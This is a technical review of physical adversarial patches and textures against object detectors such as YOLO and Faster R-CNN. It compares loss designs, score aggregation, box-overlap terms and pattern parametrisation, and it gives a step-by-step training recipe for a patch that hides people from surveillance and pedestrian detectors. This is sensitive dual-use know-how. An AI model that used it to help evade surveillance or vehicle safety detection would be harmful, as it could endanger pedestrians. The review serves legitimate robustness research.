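# Optimisation design choices in physical adversarial attacks on object detectors

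## How an attack on an object detector becomes an optimisation problem

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Detectors are used in surveillance cameras, driver assistance and aerial monitoring. A physical adversarial attack uses a printed pattern on a poster, garment or vehicle to make the detector miss or mislabel whatever carries it. To create the pattern, a researcher defines a number that measures how strongly the detector responds to the object, and a computer adjusts the pattern's colours a little at a time until that number is low.

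The pattern takes one of two forms. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed region, such as a cardboard square that someone holds. An adversarial texture covers the whole surface of a garment or object and is meant to work from many angles. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) cites the example of AdvTexture, whose designers tiled one pattern over an entire T-shirt so that it would work from every side. Attacks also differ in their aims. A hiding attack makes the object disappear from the detector's output, while a misclassification attack leaves the bounding box in place and changes the label. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add fabrication, in which the detector reports objects that do not exist. Most research on people and vehicles concerns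 hiding.

### What a detector computes

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector must determine how many objects there are and where they are. It usually does this by scoring a large, fixed set of candidate boxes spread over the image, called priors or anchors.

YOLOv2, the detector used in much of the early attack research, is a convenient example. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the network divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and scores five priors in each cell, 1,805 in total. For each prior, it outputs four box coordinates (the centre, the width and the height), an objectness score, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The objectness score is the network's estimate of how likely the prior is to contain an object of any class.

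The detector then filters its predictions in two steps. It first discards every prior whose objectness, multiplied by its highest class probability, falls below a threshold. Many priors usually remain around each real object, because neighbouring boxes all overlap it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeating with what is left.

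YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, so one pass of the network predicts boxes and classes together. Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage design, first runs a region proposal network that scores priors for objectness only. A second network then classifies the contents of the best proposals and refines their boxes. Faster R-CNN also has many candidates, about 20,000 regions per image according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *DPATCH*.

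Newer detectors drop some of these parts. FCOS works without priors, and the transformer-based DETR predicts its boxes directly, without NMS. Some models have no separate objectness score, and Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks on them use class confidence instead.

### Why hiding an object is harder than fooling a classifier

A classifier is wrong as soon as one incorrect class outscores the correct one. Hiding an object demands more. Write $s_i(x)$ for the score of prior $i$ on image $x$, $\tau$ for the detection threshold, and $O$ for the set of priors that overlap the object. The attack succeeds only if

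$$\max_{i \in O} s_i(x) < \tau,$$

so every prior in $O$ has to fall below the threshold at once. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain what happens otherwise. Suppose the pattern suppresses only the best prior. NMS would normally have deleted the runner-up as a duplicate, but with the best prior gone it keeps the runner-up, and the detector reports the same person in a slightly different box. The set $O$ also changes as the person walks across the frame or approaches the camera, since other positions and sizes of prior then fit better.

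For a time this looked like a real barrier. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues printed stop signs that a road-sign classifier misread. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues explained that the classifier had received a close crop of each sign, scaled to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's own boxes are never that exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled, with some of the surroundings included. The paper claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could defeat a detector, and two groups did so within a year.

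### Where the method came from

The key technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), came from work on classifiers. Adversarial images tended to stop working once the camera moved, so Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised the average loss over randomly sampled viewing conditions instead of the loss on one fixed image. The researcher chooses a distribution of transformations, such as rotations, brightness changes or whole 3D renderings. Each optimisation step samples some of them, applies them to the current pattern, and follows the gradient of the average loss back through the transformations. This is relatively simple for a texture on a 3D object because, for a given pose, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The group 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised texture and photographed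 it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82% of the photographs "rifle" and 2% "turtle".

Robustness has a price: the wider the distribution of viewing conditions, the more the researchers had to alter the object's appearance.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a region of the image outright, without trying to keep the change subtle. They averaged over many background photographs and positions as well as over transformations. This produced a single sticker, usable in any scene, that made a classifier report a toaster. The attack did not carry over to detectors. When Liu and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into a scene, Faster R-CNN still recognised all the other objects correctly. They then optimised a patch against the detector's box and class losses together. In purely digital tests, it cut Faster R-CNN's mean AP (a measure of detection quality,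 explained below) from 75.1 to below 1, even though the patch sat in a corner of the image, away from the objects.

The first physical successes again used stop signs. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and made it label a stop sign as a person or a sports ball. Their loss was the average classification loss over all region proposals. The pruning of overlapping proposals has no usable gradient, so at each iteration they ran the proposal stage, treated the surviving proposals as constants, and differentiated only the classification that followed. Eykholt and colleagues instead tried to hide the stop sign from YOLOv2 by minimising the highest stop-sign probability over all cells and boxes. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed their printed poster in 72.5% of video frames, and Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation, missed it in 40.2%.

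### One training step of the person patch

People are a harder target than stop signs, which are flat and always look much the same. People differ in clothing, build and pose, and have no fixed spot for a patch. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked person detection in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, using a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. Much later work followed their procedure.

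The detector was YOLOv2, and the training images came from INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs. Before optimising anything, the researchers ran the detector on the photographs and kept the boxes in which it found people. This spared them any labelling by hand, and it means that any video footage could serve as training data. The patch began as random pixels. One training step then ran as follows:

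1. Take a batch of photographs with their person boxes.
2. For each person, make a copy of the current patch and alter it at random: rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescale it, add noise, and change its brightness and contrast.
3. Paste the copy onto the person at a fixed position relative to the box.
4. Run the detector on the altered photographs.
5. Compute the loss from the detector's scores and from the patch itself.
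6. Backpropagate, which means using the chain rule to work out how a small change in each patch pixel would change the loss. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, then changes the pixels accordingly.

The attack works like ordinary neural-network training, except that it keeps the network's weights fixed ("frozen") and changes part of the image instead. Every operation between the patch and the loss, including the rotation and the pasting, must have a gradient, or the gradient cannot reach the pixels in step 6.

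The loss has three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}.$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. The maximum is a direct answer to the problem of the runner-up. At any one step the gradient comes from the top-scoring prior alone, but once that prior has dropped, another becomes the maximum and takes its turn. (The group also tried class scores, which worked less well.)

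$L_{\text{nps}}$ is the non-printability score (NPS). For each pixel it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours $C$, and adds these up:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|.$$

$L_{\text{tv}}$ is the total variation (TV) penalty, which grows with the differences between adjacent pixels. Write $v_p$ for the difference between pixel $p$ and the pixel below it, and $h_p$ for the difference between $p$ and the pixel to its right. Then

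$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{v_p^2 + h_p^2}.$$

It steers the optimiser away from fine noise and towards smooth areas of colour. The researchers set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

On the INRIA test images, the detector found 26.46% of the people with the finished patch and 87.14% with a patch of random noise applied in the same way. The noise patch serves as a control, because covering part of a person prevents some detections whatever the pattern. The baseline without any patch is 100% by construction, because the same detector supplied the boxes that counted as correct. The figures therefore measure how far the patch changed the detector's output, not how many people the detector missed to begin with.

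When the detector still found a person, the patch was usually off-centre. Step 3 had only ever placed the patch in the centre during optimisation, which made it weaker elsewhere. Printed copies seemed to work well on video if the person held them in the right place, but Thys and colleagues gave no success rate for them.

### The general objective

Nearly all the attacks in this field are versions of one formula:

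$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{I \sim D,\; \theta \sim T}\Big[ L_{\text{det}}\big( f( R_\theta( I, g(z) ) ) \big) \Big] + \alpha\, \mathrm{NPS}(g(z)) + \beta\, \mathrm{TV}(g(z)).$$

The optimiser adjusts the numbers $z$, and $g$ turns them into a pattern. The rendering function $R_\theta$ places the pattern in a photograph $I$ under random viewing conditions $\theta$. The frozen detector $f$ scores the result, and $L_{\text{det}}$ reduces the scores to one number. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the photographs $D$ and the viewing conditions $T$, which is EOT with Brown's average over backgrounds added. In practice, the program estimates this average from a new small batch at each step. Wu and colleagues use almost the same objective, with the patch pixels in place of $g(z)$ and TV as the only penalty.

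Each design choice has its place in the formula:

- **$g$ and $z$, the parametrisation.** In the simplest case $z$ is the pixels and $g$ does nothing. Chen and colleagues passed unbounded numbers through the function tanh, which keeps every colour within the valid range without a penalty. A $g$ that repeats one tile across a shirt produces a texture.
- **The size of $g(z)$, and its size after $R_\theta$.** The first is the pattern resolution, the number of pixels in which the pattern is stored. The second is the rendered size, the number it occupies in the detector's input. Wu and colleagues stored a patch of 250 × 150 pixels and resized it to fit each person.
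- **$L_{\text{det}}$, the detection loss.** The researcher decides which scores to push down and how to combine them over the priors, for instance by taking the maximum or a sum.
- **$f$, the surrogate model.** This is the detector that supplies the gradients. It may or may not be the one under test, and a sum of losses over several detectors can take its place.
- **$D$ and $T$, the simulated world.** The pattern gets practice only in the scenes and viewing conditions that these contain.
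- **$\alpha$ and $\beta$, the penalty weights.** Higher weights give smoother and more printable patterns, and leave the optimiser less freedom to lower the detection loss.
- **$\min$, the search itself.** The formula states what to minimise and is silent on how. The optimiser, the step size and the length of the run all belong here. So does staging, which splits the run into phases with, say, different distances or different penalty weights.

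These choices interact. Fine detail in a pattern is of little use if $R_\theta$ shrinks the pattern until the detail is lost, and a strong TV penalty would remove that detail anyway. So a paper that changes several parts of the formula at once and reports a stronger attack has not yet shown which change made the attack stronger.

### How researchers score the result

A white-box test uses the same detector as the optimisation, while a black-box test uses one that was not part of the optimisation and is normally harder for the attack. Definitions vary somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use a "gray-box" category for attackers with partial knowledge of the model.

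The standard measure of detection quality is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. AP averages precision over the whole precision-recall curve for one class, so it does not depend on any single threshold, and a stronger attack gives a lower AP. Wu and colleagues measured an AP of 63.6 for people with YOLOv2 on clean images. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, and a patch optimised on YOLOv2 lowered it to 10.7. In a black-box test of the same optimised patch, the AP of one version of Faster R-CNN fell from 82.2 to 21.5. The grey patch alone lowered it to 50.0, so a good part of this drop also comes from occlusion.

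Attack success rate (ASR), a simpler measure, is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim at a fixed threshold. Papers disagree on what counts as a success. Wu and colleagues require that no box appears for the person, and count a box that covers less than half of the person as a partial success. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of adversarial clothing, reports the share of video frames in which the detector misses the person. Chen and colleagues, who aimed for misclassification, required the target class to have the highest confidence of all the classes detected. An attack with an ASR of 70% in one paper may therefore not be stronger than an attack with an ASR of 50% in another. ASR and AP can also diverge within one experiment. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 in only about half of the trials, but AP fell more sharply, because the detector often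 drew several boxes around parts of a person it did find.

An attack can be tested digitally, by pasting the pattern into images by computer, or physically, by printing the pattern and photographing it. Digital tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can mislead. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared pasted patches with matched photographs of real ones in seven scenes. The success rates agreed to 93.54% overall, but in close views at a steep angle the pasted patches had high success rates while the printed ones almost never worked. The ranking of designs can also change. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that strips laid around a car worked best in simulation, where they cut objectness by 85.51% on average, but that a patch on the roof did better in real aerial images.

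### How much of the 2019 recipe is still in use

Work from 2026 suggests that most of the method developed for attacking YOLOv2 is still in use. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10, a detector many generations newer. They were studying repeated rounds of attack and defence, so they needed a dependable way to make patches and had no particular reason to invent a new one.

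| Part of the recipe | Thys, 2019 | Bayer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | YOLOv2 | YOLOv10 |
| Training photographs | INRIA | INRIA |
| Starting pattern | random pixels | random pixels |
| Score to push down | highest objectness | confidence in the class "person" |
| Penalties | TV and NPS | smoothness and valid colours |
| Random changes | rotation, scale, noise, brightness, contrast | rotation, scale, colour, perspective |
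| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW, a close relative |

The only change Bayer and colleagues had to make was to the score, because YOLOv10 has no objectness output. They instead used the raw confidence for "person" from both of the network's output heads, though they still call this the objectness loss.

Other work from the same year reuses earlier components. Woo and Lee minimise the maximum objectness score plus NPS and TV, as in 2019, and use the older YOLOv3 as their detector. *AdvSerial* (2026), which targets pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, keeps a detection loss, a TV penalty and the INRIA photographs, and adds another loss term and 3D rendering.

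Habit probably explains some of this persistence. Woo and Lee took their penalty weights from earlier papers and acknowledge not testing how the two penalties interact. Bayer and colleagues say that a different optimiser, learning rate or range of patch sizes might have given stronger patches. A single patch took them about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics card, so a thorough search over these settings would be slow.

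## Which detector output the loss attacks

Designing the detection loss $L_{\text{det}}$ requires choosing a quantity and, separately, a rule for aggregating it. The quantity is a number $q_i$ for each prior $i$, such as the objectness score $o_i$, the probability $c_i$ of the class "person", the product $o_i c_i$, or a measure of how well the predicted box covers the person. Some attacks instead use activations inside the network, mostly to affect several detectors at once. The aggregation rule combines all the $q_i$, for instance by taking the largest, averaging them, or adding up those above a threshold. The two choices are easy to confuse because papers tend to name a loss after its quantity. For example, Thys and colleagues minimise a maximum and Wu and colleagues minimise a sum, but both write the loss as $L_{\text{obj}}$.

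### Objectness, class score or their product

Thys and colleagues compared patches optimised against YOLOv2's objectness score, its class score for "person", and the product of the two. To evaluate the patches as a surveillance operator would, they set a confidence threshold of 0.4 from the precision-recall curve for unpatched images and measured how many people the detector still found.

| Patch | People still detected |
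|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised against the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised against objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Optimised against objectness | 26.46% |

The class-score patch did only about ten points better than noise. Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tends to change the label instead of removing the detection. YOLOv2's class probabilities add up to one, so lowering "person" raises some other class, and the optimiser can reduce the loss by making the patch resemble something else the network recognises. One of the patches optimised against the product looked like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. The group argued that such a patch transfers poorly to a detector whose training data had no teddy bears.

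This explains the appearance of the patches better than it explains the recall figures. A person relabelled as a teddy bear is no longer detected as a person, so frequent relabelling should have pushed recall well below 77.58%. More likely, the class-score patch usually failed to change the label. YOLOv2's class score is the probability of "person" given that the prior contains an object. When someone holds a square of cardboard over their stomach, their head, arms and legs are still visible, and nothing else in the box looks more like an object.

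The intermediate result for the product also makes sense, because the derivative of $o_i c_i$ is $c_i$ with respect to $o_i$ and $o_i$ with respect to $c_i$. For a confident detection both are close to 1, so a small decrease in either factor lowers the product by about the same amount. Part of the patch therefore goes towards lowering the class score, which is less effective than lowering $o_i$.

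Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), however, found in *Patch of Invisibility* that minimising objectness alone gave worse patches than minimising the product. Their explanation is that the product better reflects the detector's overall confidence that a person is there.

Their attack differs so much that this hardly counts as a failed replication. It uses no gradients. An image generator, pretrained on ordinary photographs, turns 128 numbers into a patch. An evolution strategy repeatedly adds random noise to those numbers, runs the detector on each resulting patch, and uses the losses to estimate which way to move the numbers. A further loss term makes the patch resemble a chosen class of object, so this attack deliberately produces the drift towards another class that Thys and colleagues saw as a defect.

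Later work has not settled on one quantity either. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight attacks published after the 2019 patch. Three minimise objectness alone, two minimise the product of objectness and class score, and one minimises the class score. The other two include the position of the box in the loss.

### Detectors without an objectness output

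On YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, an attack can target only the class score. The 2019 figures suggest that this should seriously weaken the attack.

Detectors without an objectness output do not seem to be much harder to attack. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, optimised patches on several detectors and tested each patch on its own detector, using the INRIA photographs. AP was 6.19 on YOLOv5, which has an objectness output, 7.42 on YOLOv8 and 6.95 on YOLOv9. The unpatched value is again 100 by construction. Their loss contains more than a confidence score, but they also reran the 2019 attack, which gave 13.39, 16.24 and 15.78 on the same three detectors. The newer two are slightly harder to attack in both cases, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 26% and 78% recall.

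This is probably because these networks have no objectness output, so the class score itself has to separate people from background. On an empty stretch of road, it is low for every class. The "person" score is therefore closer to YOLOv2's product of objectness and class probability than to its class probability alone. These YOLO versions also compute each class score independently, so lowering the "person" score does not force any other class score up.

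The teddy-bear problem is more of a risk in detectors that divide a fixed total probability among the object classes and a "background" or "no object" option, such as DETR or the second stage of Faster R-CNN. The probability taken away from "person" can go to that option, which hides the person, or to another class, which only changes the label. A loss based only on the "person" score is equally low in both cases. Tests of such a patch should therefore check whether the detector reports any object at that spot, not just whether it reports a person.

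Wu and colleagues had already used a person score successfully on YOLOv2. For two-stage detectors they attack the objectness score of the region proposal network, but for one-stage detectors they attack the strength of the "person" class, scaled so that a positive value means a person is present and a negative value means none is. Their YOLOv2 patch, trained with this loss, lowered the detector's AP far more than a plain grey patch did. The poor result in the 2019 comparison therefore concerns the conditional class probability and should not be generalised to all class-based scores.

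### Combining the scores of many priors

Wu and colleagues combine the scores with a squared hinge:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\, 0\}^2,$$

where $S_i$ is the score of prior $i$ on the patched image. A prior contributes nothing while its score is below −1. Above that, its contribution grows as the square of the distance from −1. The gradient with respect to $S_i$ is $2(S_i + 1)$ above −1 and zero below.

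Take four priors with scores 2, 1.5, −0.5 and −3:

| | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C | Prior D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Term in the squared hinge | 9 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient, squared hinge | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the hinge, the runner-up B gets nearly as strong a push as A, so the optimiser works on both at once. C is just on the safe side of zero, but a small change in lighting or angle could bring it back, so it gets a gentle push, while D gets none. Wu and colleagues explain this by the patch's limited "capacity", which they did not want to waste on scores already far below the detection threshold. A plain average wastes a quarter of the push on D even in this small example, and in a real image most of the thousands of priors lie on background.

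The 2019 loss uses a maximum, so it gives B no gradient until A has dropped below 1.5, and an update that lowers A may well raise B. It also takes the maximum over the entire image, so in a photograph of five people who all have patches, the gradient at each step comes from only one person. Training on batches of photographs partly compensates for this, because the top prior differs between photographs.

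However, the maximum matches the condition for success exactly, whereas a sum can improve while the highest score gets worse. Suppose an update changes the four scores to 2.5, 0, −1 and −3. The hinge loss falls from 15.5 to 13.25, although the highest score has risen. Squaring makes this less likely, because the largest scores count the most, but does not rule it out.

Some losses compromise between the two. Cao and colleagues keep only the ten most confident predictions and take the maximum over those. Yan and colleagues average the confidence of all the boxes that the detector labels "person" above some threshold. This average can rise when the patch improves. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, two boxes with confidences 0.9 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.7. If the weaker box drops to 0.39, it leaves the average and the loss jumps to 0.9. The jump matters little for a gradient method, since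 each gradient still points the right way, but it makes the loss curve a poor guide to progress. It would be a real problem for a search without gradients, which relies on the loss values alone. Lapid and colleagues add up the detections instead of averaging them, so a detection that disappears always lowers the total.

It is unclear how much the aggregation matters in practice. The arguments for the squared hinge are good, but comparing the results of Wu and colleagues with those of Thys and colleagues does not test them, because the two attacks also differ in their training photographs, patch shape, penalties and score.

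### Bringing in the position of the box

All the losses so far depend on scores and not on where the boxes are. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. When researchers compute AP, they usually count a person as found only if a reported box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

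Cao and colleagues argue that score losses exploit this rule. Such a loss lowers the confidence of well-placed boxes, and after NMS a badly placed box with moderate confidence may be what remains. AP then falls, because the IoU is too low to count, yet the detector is still reporting somebody, and a self-driving car would still brake. (They therefore count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box at all.) Their remedy is to multiply the score by the IoU:

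$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{j \in \text{top } 10}\ \big[\, o_j\, c_j\, \mathrm{IoU}(b_j, b^*) \,\big].$$

For each of the $N$ images in a batch, the program selects the ten predictions with the highest product of objectness and person score. It multiplies each product by the overlap between the predicted box $b_j$ and the largest person box $b^*$, and keeps the highest result. The group chose the largest box because a pedestrian who appears large is usually close, and therefore the most important for a car to detect.

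Overlap does not work as a target by itself. In a pilot experiment, Cao and colleagues minimised IoU alone, and the attack failed even on a single image. The optimiser reduced the IoU to around 0.6 but left the confidence high, so the person was still detected.

A loss that adds an overlap term to a score term, instead of multiplying them, can target the box with the best overlap even when that box has a low score. Suppose box A has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6, and box B has a confidence of 0.05 and an IoU of 0.95. A separate term for the highest IoU selects B, which the detector would have discarded anyway. The loss of Cao and colleagues multiplies the two values, giving 0.54 for A and about 0.05 for B, so it selects A, the box the detector would keep as its detection of the person.

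Multiplying confidence by IoU also has a weakness. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.81. The optimiser can reduce it to 0.36 by lowering either the confidence or the IoU to 0.4. Lowering the confidence brings the detection close to the threshold, but shifting the box to lower the IoU leaves a confident detection on part of the person, which the loss was supposed to prevent. Cao and colleagues saw this in some failures, where the detector reported one box around the head and another around the patch and lower body.

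Their results suggest that it was not rare. They built their attack on T-SEA, an earlier one that minimises objectness alone, and compared the patches from the two. On two datasets of fairly low-resolution photographs, with eight surrogate models each, the new patches lowered AP further in 15 of the 16 comparisons. But in five of the 16, they made a person vanish completely in fewer images than T-SEA did. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate and INRIA as the test set, for example, AP was 34.16 with the new patches and 55.73 with T-SEA, but a person vanished in only 21.65% of images, compared with 28.41% for T-SEA. On high-resolution road scenes the new patches were better by both measures, but the group had also padded the training images to imitate such scenes, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

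The same caution applies to their road test, because both the loss and the padding had again changed. A person stood still with a patch printed on A4 paper on the chest, while a car with a phone camera inside approached at about 7 km/h. The longest run of frames without a detection was 69, against 12 for the 2019 patch and 9 for T-SEA.

An ablation should be able to separate the two, and Cao and colleagues ran one with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. They compared IoU alone, class score × IoU, objectness × IoU, and the product of all three. The full product was best on every measure, and IoU alone did not help the attack. Because all four variants contain IoU, the ablation shows that an overlap loss needs the scores, but not whether a score loss needs the overlap. Testing that would require a variant that uses $o_j c_j$ without the IoU factor and keeps the padding.

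### How much the box terms add

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made that kind of comparison in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, using a digital attack on aerial and satellite images. They started with a loss on class scores alone and added one of two box terms. The first, a coordinate loss from earlier work, is designed to stretch every box until it covers the whole image. The second, their own, finds the highest IoU between each object's original box and any box the detector now reports, and minimises the average across objects. The figures below are mean AP and recall, in per cent, on one of their two datasets.

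| Loss | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 / 90.3 | 87.3 / 91.3 | 87.3 / 92.8 |
| Class scores only | 55.2 / 61.7 | 55.8 / 70.1 | 42.9 / 61.9 |
| Class scores + coordinate loss | 50.9 / 61.5 | 52.6 / 65.3 | 42.6 / 61.8 |
| Class scores + IoU loss | 47.8 / 55.8 | 47.0 / 61.5 | 39.6 / 58.0 |

Attacking the class scores without the IoU term lowered mean AP by 31 to 44 points. Adding the term lowered it by a further 3.3 to 8.8 points, a much smaller gain.

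Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of the coordinate loss to "gradient inundation". The loss is a sum of squared distances to a target of $10^5$ for each coordinate, which a perturbation confined to small regions can never reach. The derivative with respect to a coordinate therefore stays near $2 \times 10^5$ in magnitude throughout the attack, whereas the derivative of the squared class probability is at most 2. Their attack changes each pixel according to the sign of the combined gradient, so the larger term can determine the direction of change for almost every pixel. The IoU term stays between 0 and 1, and its gradient vanishes once the boxes no longer overlap. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because adding the coordinate loss slightly improved the attack on all three detectors, when it should have weakened the attack if it had overwhelmed the class scores.

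These numbers may not carry over to printed patches, because the attack computes a new, faint perturbation (at most 10/255 per pixel) for every image, while a printed pattern has to work in all of them. Mean AP and recall also count a shifted box as a miss, so the table doesn't show how many of the extra misses were objects the detector missed entirely.

For pedestrian patches, Yan and colleagues go further and attack three things at once, in a method they call TriPatch. The first part of their loss is the average confidence described above. The next is an overlap term, the average of $\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b^*_m)\, c_i$ over all confident boxes $i$ and all true person boxes $m$. The weighting by confidence answers the objection about well-placed boxes with low scores. The last part concerns NMS. It runs over pairs of boxes among the $K$ most confident:

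$$L_{\text{nms}} = \frac{1}{|P_K|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_K} \varphi\big(\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j) - \tau_{\text{nms}}\big)\, c_i\, c_j, \qquad \varphi(u) = \log(1 + e^u).$$

Here $P_K$ is the set of pairs and $\tau_{\text{nms}}$ is the overlap above which NMS deletes the weaker box, typically 0.5. Yan and colleagues intend this term to make confident boxes suppress one another, but the formula appears to do the opposite, because minimising it pushes boxes apart and NMS keeps boxes that overlap less. If a pair's overlap drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the penalty falls by about a quarter and NMS keeps both boxes instead of deleting one. Halving both confidences cuts the penalty by three quarters, so the term probably works mainly as another way of lowering confidence. When it moves boxes apart, the extra boxes count as false positives and lower AP without hiding anyone.

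TriPatch gets lower AP than its predecessors. On YOLOv5 it gets 6.19, compared with 8.76 for T-SEA and 13.39 for the 2019 attack. In the same order, the figures are 7.42, 12.35 and 16.24 on YOLOv8, and 28.40, 31.16 and 39.41 on Faster R-CNN, the hardest of the eight detectors to attack. TriPatch also has its own colour and smoothness penalty, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the loss terms alone. In an ablation on YOLOv5, removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack. This is better evidence that each term contributes, but it does not show whether the NMS term works as its designers intended.

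*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an attack that maximises the detector's entire training loss instead of targeting one chosen output. For Faster R-CNN, this loss is the sum of a classification loss, an objectness loss and two box-position losses, one for each stage. The paper reports how each of these changed, relative to its starting value, over as many as 150,000 iterations, mostly on models trained to find vehicles from above.

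The classification loss rose the most. The objectness loss rose roughly a third as much in most of the models, and about as much as the classification loss in a model with only one class to predict. The box loss of the proposal stage hardly changed, and that of the second stage fell, even though the optimiser was maximising the total loss. The second-stage box loss may have fallen because Faster R-CNN computes it only for proposals that match an object, and a patch that attracts proposals to itself leaves fewer of those. Scores seem to be much easier to change than boxes, which is consistent with the failure of the IoU-only pilot.

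The price of such a general loss is that it rewards any mistake, and false alarms are mistakes too. On the single-class model, the smaller of two patches lowered mean AP from 0.71 to 0.14 but mean recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector was still finding the vehicles and was reporting many more that did not exist, mostly on the patch itself. For a decoy that would be a success, and for camouflage a failure. (Printed copies achieved neither. On the roof of a Jeep filmed by a drone, they had no apparent effect in any frame.)

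*PapMOT* (2025) targets multiple-object tracking, in which a program links detections from frame to frame and gives each person a lasting identity. Its loss lowers the average detection score of the people who carry a patch, and includes a box term so that the patch produces its own detection, with about the same height and width as the person's real box. The tracker then attaches the person's identity to this false box. Hiding the person would not be enough to transfer the identity, because there would be no other box to attach it to.

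## How the pattern is represented and constrained

The optimiser adjusts a set of numbers $z$, which a function $g$ turns into a pattern. The loss gradient must reach $z$, whichever output the loss targets. A researcher may want the pattern to be smooth or to use only certain colours. A hard constraint builds such a rule into $g$, so every $z$ satisfies it. A soft constraint instead adds a weighted penalty to the loss for breaking the rule. The pattern can then break the rule where this lowers the detection loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty.

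The simplest representation is free pixels, where $z$ holds the colour values themselves. A patch of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, three per pixel. The only constraint is that each value must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping enforces this strictly by resetting any value that leaves the range after an update. A change of variables, such as the tanh function in Chen and colleagues' stop-sign attack, also enforces it strictly by setting $p = (\tanh z + 1)/2$, so $z$ can be any number. The gradient with respect to $z$ then carries a factor of $(1 - \tanh^2 z)/2$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 for a colour value of 0.99. Nearly saturated colours therefore change slowly, although Adam partly compensates by rescaling the step for each variable. A soft alternative is to penalise values outside the range.

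At a given resolution, every other representation can produce only some of the patterns that free pixels can. The best free-pixel pattern is therefore at least as strong as the best restricted one on the detector and images used in the optimisation. If a restricted pattern performs better in an experiment, either the free-pixel search did not reach its optimum, or the restriction helped the pattern work on images, detectors or viewing conditions that the optimisation did not include.

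### Principal components and superpixels

How many numbers does an effective patch need? Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenpatches*, optimised 375 patches against YOLOv7 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. They then rebuilt each patch as a weighted sum of the first $k$ components:

$$\hat{P}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_{ij} E_j.$$

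Only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ can vary, and any pattern that is not a mixture of the components $E_j$ is impossible.

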